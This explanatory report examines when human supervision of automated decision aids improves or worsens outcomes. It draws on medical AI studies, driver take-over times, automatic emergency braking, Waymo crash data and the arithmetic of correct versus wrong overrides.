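# When human oversight of automated decision aids helps and when it harms performance

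## What it means to supervise a decision aid, and how to tell whether it works

A decision aid is a system that recommends, classifies, warns or acts on a decision for which a person keeps some responsibility. Examples include autopilots, programs that score loan applicants and software that marks suspicious patches on medical scans. The aid's supervisor is the person who can accept, correct or stop what it does. Organisations usually appoint supervisors to catch the aid's errors, and sometimes the law requires them to, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems. Engineers and psychologists began studying this kind of supervision decades ago in cockpits, power stations and factories, where machines took over routine work and people stayed on to watch them. Much of the current debate is about medicine.

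*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a routine case. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound, finds a nodule and judges it to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If the physician accepts the flag, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the physician overrides it, the physician must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient's treatment is delayed and the physician may be liable.

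Over a year, the tool may be right about nodules more often than the physician and still be wrong about a particular nodule. A hospital therefore needs to know whether its patients do better with physician and tool together than with either alone, and under what conditions adding the physician makes patients' outcomes worse.

### Kinds of aid and kinds of supervision

The simplest aid is an alarm, which signals only when some condition arises, so the supervisor has to decide how much to trust its silence. A recommendation gives a verdict or score on a particular case, as the thyroid tool does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool that highlights suspect regions on head CT scans and gives a probability of bleeding, while a radiologist or emergency clinician decides what to do. Other aids act by themselves but let a person veto the action. Raytheon,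 which makes the Patriot air-defence battery, describes it as operating automatically with a human able to override it, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A recommendation has no effect if nobody reads it, whereas an automatic action goes ahead unless someone stops it in time.

Supervision also takes different forms. A person "in the loop" takes part in each decision, typically by approving or correcting it. A person "on the loop" watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) defines both terms and ties the second to low-risk systems. That fits poorly with missile defence, where the stakes are very high but the need for speed limits people's part in individual decisions. Supervisors can also do most of their work in advance by setting limits on what a system may do. *Hands on the Trigger*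 (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system and the Phalanx close-in gun can all select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. These arrangements overlap, since a crew that has set the conditions may still hold a veto.

Some supervision happens over longer periods or after the event. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) includes post-hoc auditing, real-time monitoring and steering among the ways of overseeing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital, a senior radiologist audits past diagnoses and a safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Such work can improve the aid for later patients but cannot help one whose scan it has just misread, so *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*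 (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), concentrates on real-time oversight, when a person can still intervene before the output takes effect.

How much is left for the person to do depends on the degree of automation. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, researchers define this degree as higher when a system reaches a later stage of the task or does more within a stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor may draw attention to an abnormal symptom, a program may combine symptoms into a diagnosis, another may recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump may deliver the drug. Within the stage of choosing an action, a modest aid lists some options, a stronger one selects an option and proceeds unless the person vetoes it, and the strongest decides with no human involvement.

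This only ranks aids by how automated they are. It doesn't establish that one aid is, say, twice as automated as another, and some pairs can't be ranked at all. For example, one system might decide the diagnosis but offer nothing on treatment, while another leaves the diagnosis to the physician and suggests a treatment. The first automates an early stage to a high degree and the second automates a later stage to a lower degree, so neither is clearly more automated overall.

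Cars have a simpler scale, from 0 to 5, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) summarise in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. Up to Level 2 the human is driving, even with both feet off the pedals. At Level 3 the car relies less on the driver unless it requests help, and at Levels 4 and 5 it never requires human intervention. Between Levels 2 and 3 the driver's job changes from driving with assistance to being ready to drive, which is a different and perhaps harder skill.

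### Three results and two tests

Judging any of these arrangements requires measuring the person alone, the aid alone, and the two together (joint performance) on the same cases. Evaluations often include only two of these. For example, a hospital that compares its physicians' performance before and after buying a tool does not learn how the tool would have performed unsupervised.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasonable definitions of success: joint performance exceeds that of the aid alone, or joint performance does not fall below that of the person alone. The invented clinic below shows how much the two definitions can differ. The figures are correct readings per 1,000 scans.

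| | Person alone | Aid alone | Joint | Beats the aid alone? | At least matches the person alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 800 | 900 | 850 | No | Yes |
| Month after a faulty software update | 800 | 600 | 700 | Yes | No |

In the ordinary month, the clinic's physicians read 50 more scans correctly with the aid than without it, but 50 fewer than the aid would have read correctly on its own. The first comparison bears on whether to bring in the aid, and the second on whether to keep physicians reading the scans once the aid is there.

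The arithmetic behind the first test is short. Let A be the number of cases the aid gets right alone, C the number of its errors that the supervisor corrects, and S the number of its right answers that the supervisor spoils. Joint performance is then

J = A + C − S,

and it beats the aid alone exactly when C is larger than S. Suppose that in the ordinary month the physicians corrected 40 of the aid's 100 errors and overruled it wrongly on 90 of the 900 scans it had read correctly. They did catch errors, quite a few of them, and the result still fell from 900 to 850. A count of errors caught is therefore poor evidence that supervision works unless a count of right answers spoiled comes with it. The second test has the same form from the other side: the aid must mend at least as many of the person's errors as it causes.

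The harder test is the comparison with whichever does better alone, the person or the aid, because a joint result that matches the better one already beats the other. The supervisor may not know whether the aid is faulty in a given month. With one faulty month a year, the invented clinic would average 875 correct readings a month from the aid alone and about 838 under supervision. Supervision loses 50 correct readings in an ordinary month and gains 100 in a faulty one, so it would break even against the aid alone only if one month in three were faulty.

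That calculation counts all errors equally, which few hospitals would do. Suppose the aid's 100 errors in the ordinary month were 10 missed cancers and 90 false alarms, while the 150 joint errors were 5 missed cancers and 145 false alarms. Supervision then prevented five missed cancers but added 55 false alarms, so it passes the first test if a missed cancer is worse than eleven false alarms. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for a supervisor: taking over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do reliably, detecting its errors and deciding whether to override them, and what they call synergy, where person and system together do better than either alone. Only synergy guarantees passing both tests, but a clinic that needs someone to take over when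 the software crashes may reasonably settle for less.

A supervisor can rely on an aid too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Underuse is rejecting or discounting advice that is right, or that is more reliable than one's own judgement. Warning people against one can push them towards the other, and the endocrinologist with the flagged nodule cannot tell from the flag alone which is the danger. To defer whenever the aid is right and intervene whenever it is wrong, a supervisor would need what In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* calls a "God's eye view" of its recommendations, or at least some sign from the system of how far to rely on it in the case at hand.

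### The dispute

One side argues for removing the person. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a perspective in the medical journal JAMA, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks, from eliciting information and listing possible diagnoses to managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen, because the AI is improving quickly while physicians who depend on it lose skill. Once an aid is consistently better than a person, they argue, putting the person in or on the loop to correct its errors will probably make its performance worse. Emanuel explained in an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that doctors are likely to make more mistakes when they overrule the AI; in the terms above, S outgrows C. Human oversight can also slow the system down,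 and the EDPS paper quotes a warning by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that in a hybrid system "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed". The paper also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described what she called an impossible task: organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

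The other side blames how organisations build and staff these systems. The classic statement is Norman's *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), which uses a thought experiment about a captain who hands the flying to either the autopilot or the first officer. In both cases the captain is no longer flying the plane. But a first officer who had to keep correcting in one direction would mention it, and the captain would look for the cause, whereas an autopilot of the time made the same corrections with hardly a sign. Norman concluded that the problem was missing feedback, which better design could supply. Staffing matters too. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and its advisors had the authority to override the result. But according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance, and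 some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. On this view, an advisor's failure to correct the algorithm under those conditions is no evidence about what people can do. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, an opinion piece in Military Times (2026), calls a person whose sole function is to approve a machine's actions "a design failure". Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* reports a commentary saying that a clinician would instead need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical means of intervening.

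Neither side thinks that placing a person beside a machine makes it safe. They disagree about whether better design and staffing can get the person to correct more errors than he or she introduces by overriding right answers, and that depends partly on how good the aid is. Norman was writing about machines that were capable enough to take over control from people but could not handle every abnormal situation, and he thought they should become either less intelligent or more so. Emanuel and colleagues believe that medical AI is about to move beyond that intermediate level, at least for cognitive tasks. If they are right, a supervisor will have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override by mistake, so even a very good interface will help less. But a physician might still easily spot the few errors such an aid makes. Removing the physician fixes performance at the aid's own level,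 as In-Mind notes, and so gives up any chance of doing better.

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, replied in Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. The second point could hold even if supervision failed both tests of accuracy.

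## Reaction time: when a person can act soon enough to matter

An endocrinologist can think about a flagged nodule overnight, but a driver whose automated car has failed to detect a stopped van may have one second to act. In tasks like driving, lack of time can by itself be an argument for removing the person. Suppose someone must act within a second to prevent harm, and the supervisor needs two. However good the supervisor's judgement, the supervisor corrects none of the machine's errors, so C is zero in the formula J = A + C − S. The supervisor may still interfere with an action that was right, so S can be above zero. Joint performance therefore cannot exceed that of the aid alone.

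If the machine has to wait for permission, its correct answers also come too late, and A falls. The argument holds even if the machine's judgment is no better than a person's, because a moderately accurate machine that brakes in time will prevent more crashes than an excellent driver who brakes after the impact.

### Comparing the response with the time budget

The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for road-safety engineers, divides a driver's response into detection, identification, decision and response. A driver coming round a bend sees a shape in the lane, recognises it as a stopped van, chooses between braking and steering round it, and moves a foot to the pedal. The person can prevent the harm only if

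time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget.

The time budget runs from the first sign of the problem to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. The driver's reaction time ends when they start to press the brake pedal. The car then needs time to stop, which shortens the time budget.

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres a second, or about 42 metres in 1.5 seconds. Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 55 metres. If the van comes into view 120 metres ahead, the driver has to start braking with 55 metres left, so there are (120 − 55) / 27.8, or about 2.3, seconds to respond. The table shows the result for three distances and three response times, assuming for simplicity that the brakes reach full force at once. The response times are 0.2 seconds for a fast automatic system, 1.5 seconds for an attentive but surprised driver,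 and 2.7 seconds for a driver taking over from automation.

| Van comes into view at | Time budget | Response in 0.2 s | Response in 1.5 s | Response in 2.7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0.9 s | Stops 19 m short | Hits at about 55 km/h | Hits at about 95 km/h |
| 120 m | 2.3 s | Stops 59 m short | Stops 23 m short | Hits at about 43 km/h |
| 160 m | 3.8 s | Stops 99 m short | Stops 63 m short | Stops 30 m short |

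At 160 metres all three stop in time, so the machine's faster reaction is no reason to prefer it, but at 80 metres only the machine stops in time. The time available also depends on the equipment. A sensor that detects the van at 160 metres instead of 80 gives the driver almost three more seconds, far more than anyone could gain by being more alert.

### How long people take

An adult takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. The person knows what will appear and what to do about it, so understanding and deciding take almost no time. Braking takes longer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people took 0.87 seconds on average to brake even for a conspicuous red stop sign.

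People take longer to react when they are surprised. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) quotes an influential set of reaction times for drivers: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected one and 1.5 seconds for a surprise intrusion. Four braking studies reported in *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* gave a mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object. According to the National Academies, road designers in the United States allow 2.5 seconds, which is meant to cover most drivers in most conditions.

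Engström and colleagues, who work for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, object to treating reaction time as a property of the driver. In experiments where the car in front brakes, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the traffic situation explained 88% of the variation between studies. Response times depended on the time gap between the two cars when the leading one began to brake.

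*A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) found similar evidence in recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. It measured looming, the rate at which the vehicle ahead expands in the driver's view relative to its size. Drivers typically began braking less than a second after looming passed a threshold, and they reacted faster still when the situation was more urgent. Some of the time that earlier researchers had counted as slow reaction therefore passed before the driver had a pressing reason to brake.

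Supervisors of automated cars have more to do, because they may need to put down a phone, look up and work out what is happening before they can choose an action. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The 520 average take-over times they collected ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The mean was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, mostly those with eight seconds or less before a collision, and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency.

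The longest times mostly come from drivers who had no need to hurry. The average of nearly 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise found a mean take-over time of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to take over, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats. A take-over time measured in a relaxed situation is therefore weak evidence of whether the same person could manage an urgent one.

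Some of the delay is avoidable. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments and found that holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average, and that drivers were a second faster at their second take-over than at their first. Drivers also responded 1.41 seconds sooner to warnings by sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, which is 39 metres of travel at 100 km/h, although few studies made that comparison.

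Reports from real cars give shorter times. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers. But manufacturers train their test drivers to expect failures, and an ordinary owner may take considerably longer.

### Why the average is a poor guide

Take-over times have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget that suits the average driver is too short for many others. Liang and colleagues list an experiment in which young drivers in moderate traffic took 3.32 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. If individual times followed a log-normal curve, a common model for data with a long right tail, a budget equal to the average would be too short for about 42% of drivers. Five seconds would be too short for about 12%, seven for about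 2%, and eight for about 1%, which would still mean 10,000 late responses in a million take-overs. Real drivers speed up somewhat when they have less time, so these estimates probably exaggerate the failures at the shortest budgets.

Zhang and colleagues warn that such outliers, not the mean, determine the risk of collision, and they decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data. Their averages are also too favourable, because experimenters usually left out participants who never responded, so a driver who fell asleep may not be counted. Markkula and colleagues made similar exclusions in their study of real crashes. They left out 11 events in which the driver was still looking away from the road at the collision or the moment of closest approach, and 13 more in which the driver had last closed his or her eyes instead of glancing away. These exclusions were reasonable for modelling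 how people brake once they see a threat, but anyone who uses the results to decide how long a supervisor needs has to include those drivers. Designers can go badly wrong by assuming a prompt response, as Boeing did with the pilots of the 737 MAX.

A fast take-over can also be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who had little time to take over responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. The danger often keeps growing after the driver has taken control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings of ordinary drivers using Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 take-overs, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time remaining before a collision reached a lower minimum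 in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time remaining was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

A driver can be formally in control for more than a second before the situation starts to improve. Wang and Zhou also found that in 65.6% of the take-overs that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun to do so before the system disengaged. Many of these drivers had evidently noticed for themselves that they needed to act. However, recordings of take-overs cannot include the occasions when a driver should have taken over but didn't.

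### Machines that act without waiting

Automatic emergency braking gives a fairly direct test of the argument from speed, because some cars only warn the driver and others also apply the brakes. A warning shortens the time to notice but leaves the other three stages to the driver. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared police-reported crash rates for cars with and without these systems. Compared with cars that had neither system, cars with only a warning had 27% fewer crashes in which they struck the car in front, and cars that also braked automatically had 50% fewer. The two systems were on different models, which had different buyers, so the gap is only a rough measure of what automatic braking added.

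The US Air Force began using an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually projects the aircraft's path over a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has not pulled up by the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level and puts the aircraft into a climb. In 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out in a hard turn. Because the pilot was unconscious, no improvement to the cockpit display would have helped. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

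In both cases a person still drives or flies, and the machine intervenes only when that person has almost run out of time to act. Waiting this long does no harm, because the machine is fast enough to act in the time that remains. A pilot who is flying low on purpose can continue without interruption, and can override the recovery if it begins.

Automatic action can also give people more time. US stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Traders can use the 15-minute halts to find out what is going on. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in a heavily traded stock-index future for just five seconds. According to the joint report by the two US market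 regulators, prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. Nobody could have assessed the market and called that halt by hand in time.

Close-in missile defence leaves a person less time to act. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the last two kilometres to a ship in 6.7 seconds. At 900 metres per second it takes 2.2 seconds, and a gun such as Phalanx needs part of that to aim, fire and hit. A sailor who had to confirm each target at that speed would have less time than the average driver in a simulator needs to take hold of the steering wheel.

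### How much of Waymo's advantage is speed

Waymo's taxis operate with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo reports 271.3 million such miles up to June 2026 and compares its crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its taxis had 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, 95% fewer than the 0.21 expected of human drivers. Crashes with any injury were 82% less frequent. Waymo adjusted the human figures for the mix of streets it serves and for injury crashes that people do not report to the police, but it acknowledges that no comparison is perfect.

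An outside study covering less driving reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024 that included only those serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind these figures, also reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did.

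These large differences do not show how much a quick response contributes, because average human drivers include people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. For a fairer test of speed, Waymo uses NIEON, a computer model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with either Waymo's system or the NIEON model responding to the driver who started the conflict. Waymo's system prevented 12 of 16 collisions and removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 10 collisions and 84% for NIEON.

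The simulated human achieved about nine-tenths of the machine's reduction in risk by being sober and watching the road, so human reflexes were usually fast enough, at least in these conflicts. However, there were only sixteen cases, and the researchers were testing Waymo's own product with Waymo's own model. The result also gives limited support to human supervision, because Scanlon and colleagues note that no such consistently attentive driver exists, and people who monitor automation for long periods tend to lose attention.

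None of these comparisons includes the same taxis with a supervisor ready to take the wheel. A supervisor would probably add little in conflicts lasting a second or two, but it is unclear whether one would help in slower situations.

### Where the argument from speed stops

The argument applies to individual situations, and most systems encounter both fast and slow ones. Suppose an automated car makes 100 dangerous errors, of which 70 leave the driver less than a second to react and 30 leave ten seconds or more. The driver can correct at most 30. Removing human supervision because of the 70 would lose the chance to correct the 30. The car could instead act by itself in the short emergencies and leave the longer ones to the driver.

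Designers also decide, within limits, how much time a person has to respond. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran an autonomous-helicopter programme at Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that when designers do not know how to make a machine handle something, they hand control back to a person who may have "zero chance of success". The computer in his own system returns a task only once the pilot is ready. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend longer-range sensors, and doubt that new kinds of warning will help much.

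Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that outcomes improve when a warning gives drivers more time than they need to take over, but get worse when it comes unnecessarily early. A driver may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. The researchers propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in each situation and add a margin, but this still needs testing.

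Speed is also worth little if the machine has misread the situation. Engström and colleagues describe a response as a belief that shifts as evidence comes in, until it crosses a threshold for action. With a low threshold the response comes quickly but sometimes when nothing was wrong, and with a high one it may come too late. Where the threshold should lie depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, H the harm that acting now would prevent and F the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Acting now is better than not acting when

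p × H > (1 − p) × F.

If a collision is 20 times as harmful as needless braking, the car should brake whenever the probability of a collision is above 1/21, or about 5%. Close to that threshold, nearly all of its interventions will be unnecessary. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it should brake only when the probability is above 50%. Faster processing will not correct a system whose designers misjudged the probabilities or the relative harms. In 2003, Patriot batteries with software biased towards firing shot down two allied aircraft. Cars have a milder version of the problem. When the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation in February 2022, it had received 354 complaints from Tesla owners about sudden braking for no apparent reason.

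A machine that responds quickly can wait before acting. If it has three seconds and needs 0.2 to respond, it can use the other 2.8 to gather evidence, as the F-16's system does when it holds off until the last moment. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) makes a related point about human drivers, who sometimes do best to wait when a conflict is uncertain because an evasive manoeuvre can come too early. Waymo (2026) has since introduced a model of a careful, competent driver that goes beyond NIEON by simulating how the driver handles uncertainty about other people's intentions and chooses between braking and swerving, in addition to when the driver reacts.

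When the machine acts wrongly, a person who had too little time to act also has too little time to correct it. A driver whose car brakes hard for a shadow can press the accelerator, but perhaps not before the car behind hits it. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A mistaken five-second trading halt loses a little business and ends by itself, but nobody can undo an interceptor's strike on an airliner. The argument from speed is therefore strongest where the fast action is a pause or a return to a safe state, and weaker where the action is irreversible and friend and foe are hard to tell apart.

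### Supervision by limits set in advance

When no one can step in during the event, people can decide beforehand what the machine may do. For example, officials and exchanges debated for months over the percentages that trigger a trading halt, which a computer applies in an instant. A ship's captain can switch a defensive gun to automatic when missiles are likely and keep it off when friendly aircraft are near. Waymo chooses which cities and roads its cars serve. People have minutes to years to make these decisions, so human response times are no obstacle.

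Testing before release also lets people supervise thousands of future emergencies at once, with as much time as they like to examine each simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo compares its system with the NIEON model in simulated conflicts and uses the result as one of several conditions for deployment. People can make the test harder by giving the NIEON model a shorter response time.

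People who set limits in advance have to judge cases they have not yet seen. A captain watching an approaching aircraft may know that it is an airliner running late, while a rule written months earlier can refer only to things like speed, height and heading. Limits set in advance therefore work best where the dangerous situations resemble one another. They are better suited to keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground, which is always an obstacle, than to air defense, where an approaching aircraft may not be an enemy.

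Review after the event can correct the limits, but it also has to happen soon enough. The harm a faulty system does is roughly the harm per hour multiplied by the hours until someone notices and stops it. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. No person could have checked each order, but someone with the authority to shut the system down could have prevented most of the loss by doing so after five minutes.

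Outsiders cannot yet act that quickly on driverless cars. IIHS had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and judge the severity of 736 crashes from their descriptions. It could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies do not disclose their driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

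## How the judgements of a person and an aid combine

When a supervisor has time to act, the pair is more accurate than the aid alone only if the supervisor corrects more errors than they introduce. Expressing corrections and new errors as rates instead of counts shows how good a supervisor has to be and how fast that requirement rises as aids improve.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose the aid is right with probability a. When it is wrong, the supervisor overrides it at rate h and replaces its answer with the correct one with probability r. When it is right, the supervisor overrides it at rate f, and every such override is an error. Supervision raises accuracy only if

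(1 − a) × h × r > a × f.

The left side is the share of all cases in which the supervisor corrects a wrong answer, and the right side is the share in which the supervisor replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The probability r matters when there are more than two possible answers, since a physician may see that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing the correct one. With a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the correct one, so r is 1.

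In this example, a supervisor notices 60% of the aid's errors and corrects 90% of those, so h × r is 0.54. The supervisor also wrongly overrides 5% of the aid's right answers. The figures below are per 100 cases.

| Aid's accuracy | Errors put right | Right answers spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.8 | 4.0 | +6.8 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 4.5 | +0.9 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 4.8 | −2.1 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 5.0 | −4.4 |

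The supervisor is equally skilful in every row, but a more accurate aid leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The two effects balance when the aid is about 91.5% accurate. Rearranging the inequality shows that the supervisor improves accuracy only if h × r / f exceeds the odds that the aid is right, a / (1 − a). This supervisor's ratio is 10.8, so they improve on an aid with odds of 4 to 1 (80% accurate) but make results worse with one at 19 to 1 (95% accurate). To improve on the 99% aid, the supervisor would have to wrongly override fewer than about one in 180 of its right answers.

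In practice, the rates may change with the aid. If a better aid makes only glaring mistakes, such as prescribing an adult's dose for an infant, h will rise. If its remaining mistakes are subtle, h will fall, and the table will make supervision look better than it is.

Errors also differ in cost. Let K be the average harm that a successful correction prevents and L the average harm that a wrong override causes. Supervision then reduces harm when

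(1 − a) × h × r × K > a × f × L.

The supervisor above does more good than harm if K is at least 1.8 times L with the 95% aid, or about nine times L with the 99% aid. Those ratios are quite possible when one kind of error means a missed tumour and the other means a second scan. The right-hand side should also include the supervisor's time.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a version of the accuracy condition. Suppose the aid is more accurate than the person, and the person never rejects an answer that both of them reached. The pair is then more accurate than either alone exactly when the person's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. The paper also gives counts from seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a real or simulated AI system's answer, and decided again. The percentages below are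 calculated from those counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Aid alone | Joint | Aid's errors corrected | Aid's right answers overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
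| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |

The radiologists reading knee scans corrected 203 of the aid's errors, two-thirds of the total, but did worse than the aid because they overrode 249 of its correct answers. The endoscopists looking at colorectal lesions corrected a much smaller share of errors but did seven points better than the aid because they rarely overrode its correct answers.

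Clinicians and the aid together did better than either alone only in the last three studies, where the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the aid to begin with. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong aid discourages people from correcting it. That description fits the heart tracings better than the knee scans, because the radiologists who read the knee scans were not deferring too much. When the aid was right and their first answer was wrong, they kept their own answer 84% of the time.

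### Sensitivity and threshold

A supervisor who becomes more suspicious of an aid will usually override more of both its errors and its right answers, so h and f tend to rise together. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell cases apart from their readiness to act.

Signal detection theory treats a radiologist as privately giving each scan a score for how suspicious it looks. Scans with a tumour score higher on average, but some healthy scans score higher than some diseased ones. In the theory's basic version, the scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves have equal width. The sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. At a d' of 0 the radiologist is guessing, and at a d' of 3 the curves barely overlap.

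The radiologist also needs a threshold, the score above which he or she reports a tumour. With a d' of 2 and a threshold halfway between the averages, the radiologist catches 84% of tumours and flags 16% of healthy scans. If the radiologist lowers the threshold by one standard deviation, he or she catches 98% of tumours and flags half of the healthy scans. The sensitivity is the same in both cases, which anyone can check from the two rates:

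d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Since z(84%) is about +1 and z(16%) is about −1, d' is about 2.

A person should adjust their threshold for reporting a problem to the aid's output, because a problem is more likely when the alarm sounds. As with automatic braking, the best threshold depends on how likely a problem is and how bad each kind of error is. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives an example in which the person and the alarm are equally good at telling real problems from harmless cases (both have a d' of 1) and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. If half of all cases are real problems, the paper's thresholds imply that a person without the aid should report 88% of real problems and 58% of harmless cases.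 With the aid, the person should report 97% of real problems and 79% of harmless cases when the alarm sounds, and 57% of real problems and 21% of harmless cases when it doesn't. An ideal supervisor therefore never simply obeys or ignores the alarm, but requires stronger evidence to contradict it than to agree with it.

### The most that two detectors can achieve

Suppose first that the aid passes on its full score, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the person's. The best policy is to add the two scores, weighting each in proportion to its sensitivity. The distances between the averages then add up faster than the random variation does, because independent errors partly cancel, and the combined sensitivity is

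√(d'H² + d'A²),

where H stands for the human and A for the aid. This is Pythagoras's rule for the long side of a right-angled triangle. Two partners with a d' of 1 reach 1.41 together, while partners with 1 and 2 reach 2.24.

Many aids give only a yes or a no, which discards the difference between a borderline case and an obvious one. Meyer and Kuchar computed the best achievable result for such aids by trying thresholds for the aid and letting the person adjust optimally to each. They found that a simple formula fits the results closely:

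√(d'H² + d'A² − 0.3 × d'H × d'A).

By their exact calculation, two partners who each have a d' of 1 now reach about 1.3. A person with a d' of 1 reaches 1.08 with an aid at 0.5 and 2.06 with an aid at 2, so in both cases the weaker partner adds almost nothing. The formula is only approximate. When the aid is less than three-tenths as sensitive as the person, the formula gives a result slightly below the person's own d', although the best possible combination cannot be worse than the person alone.

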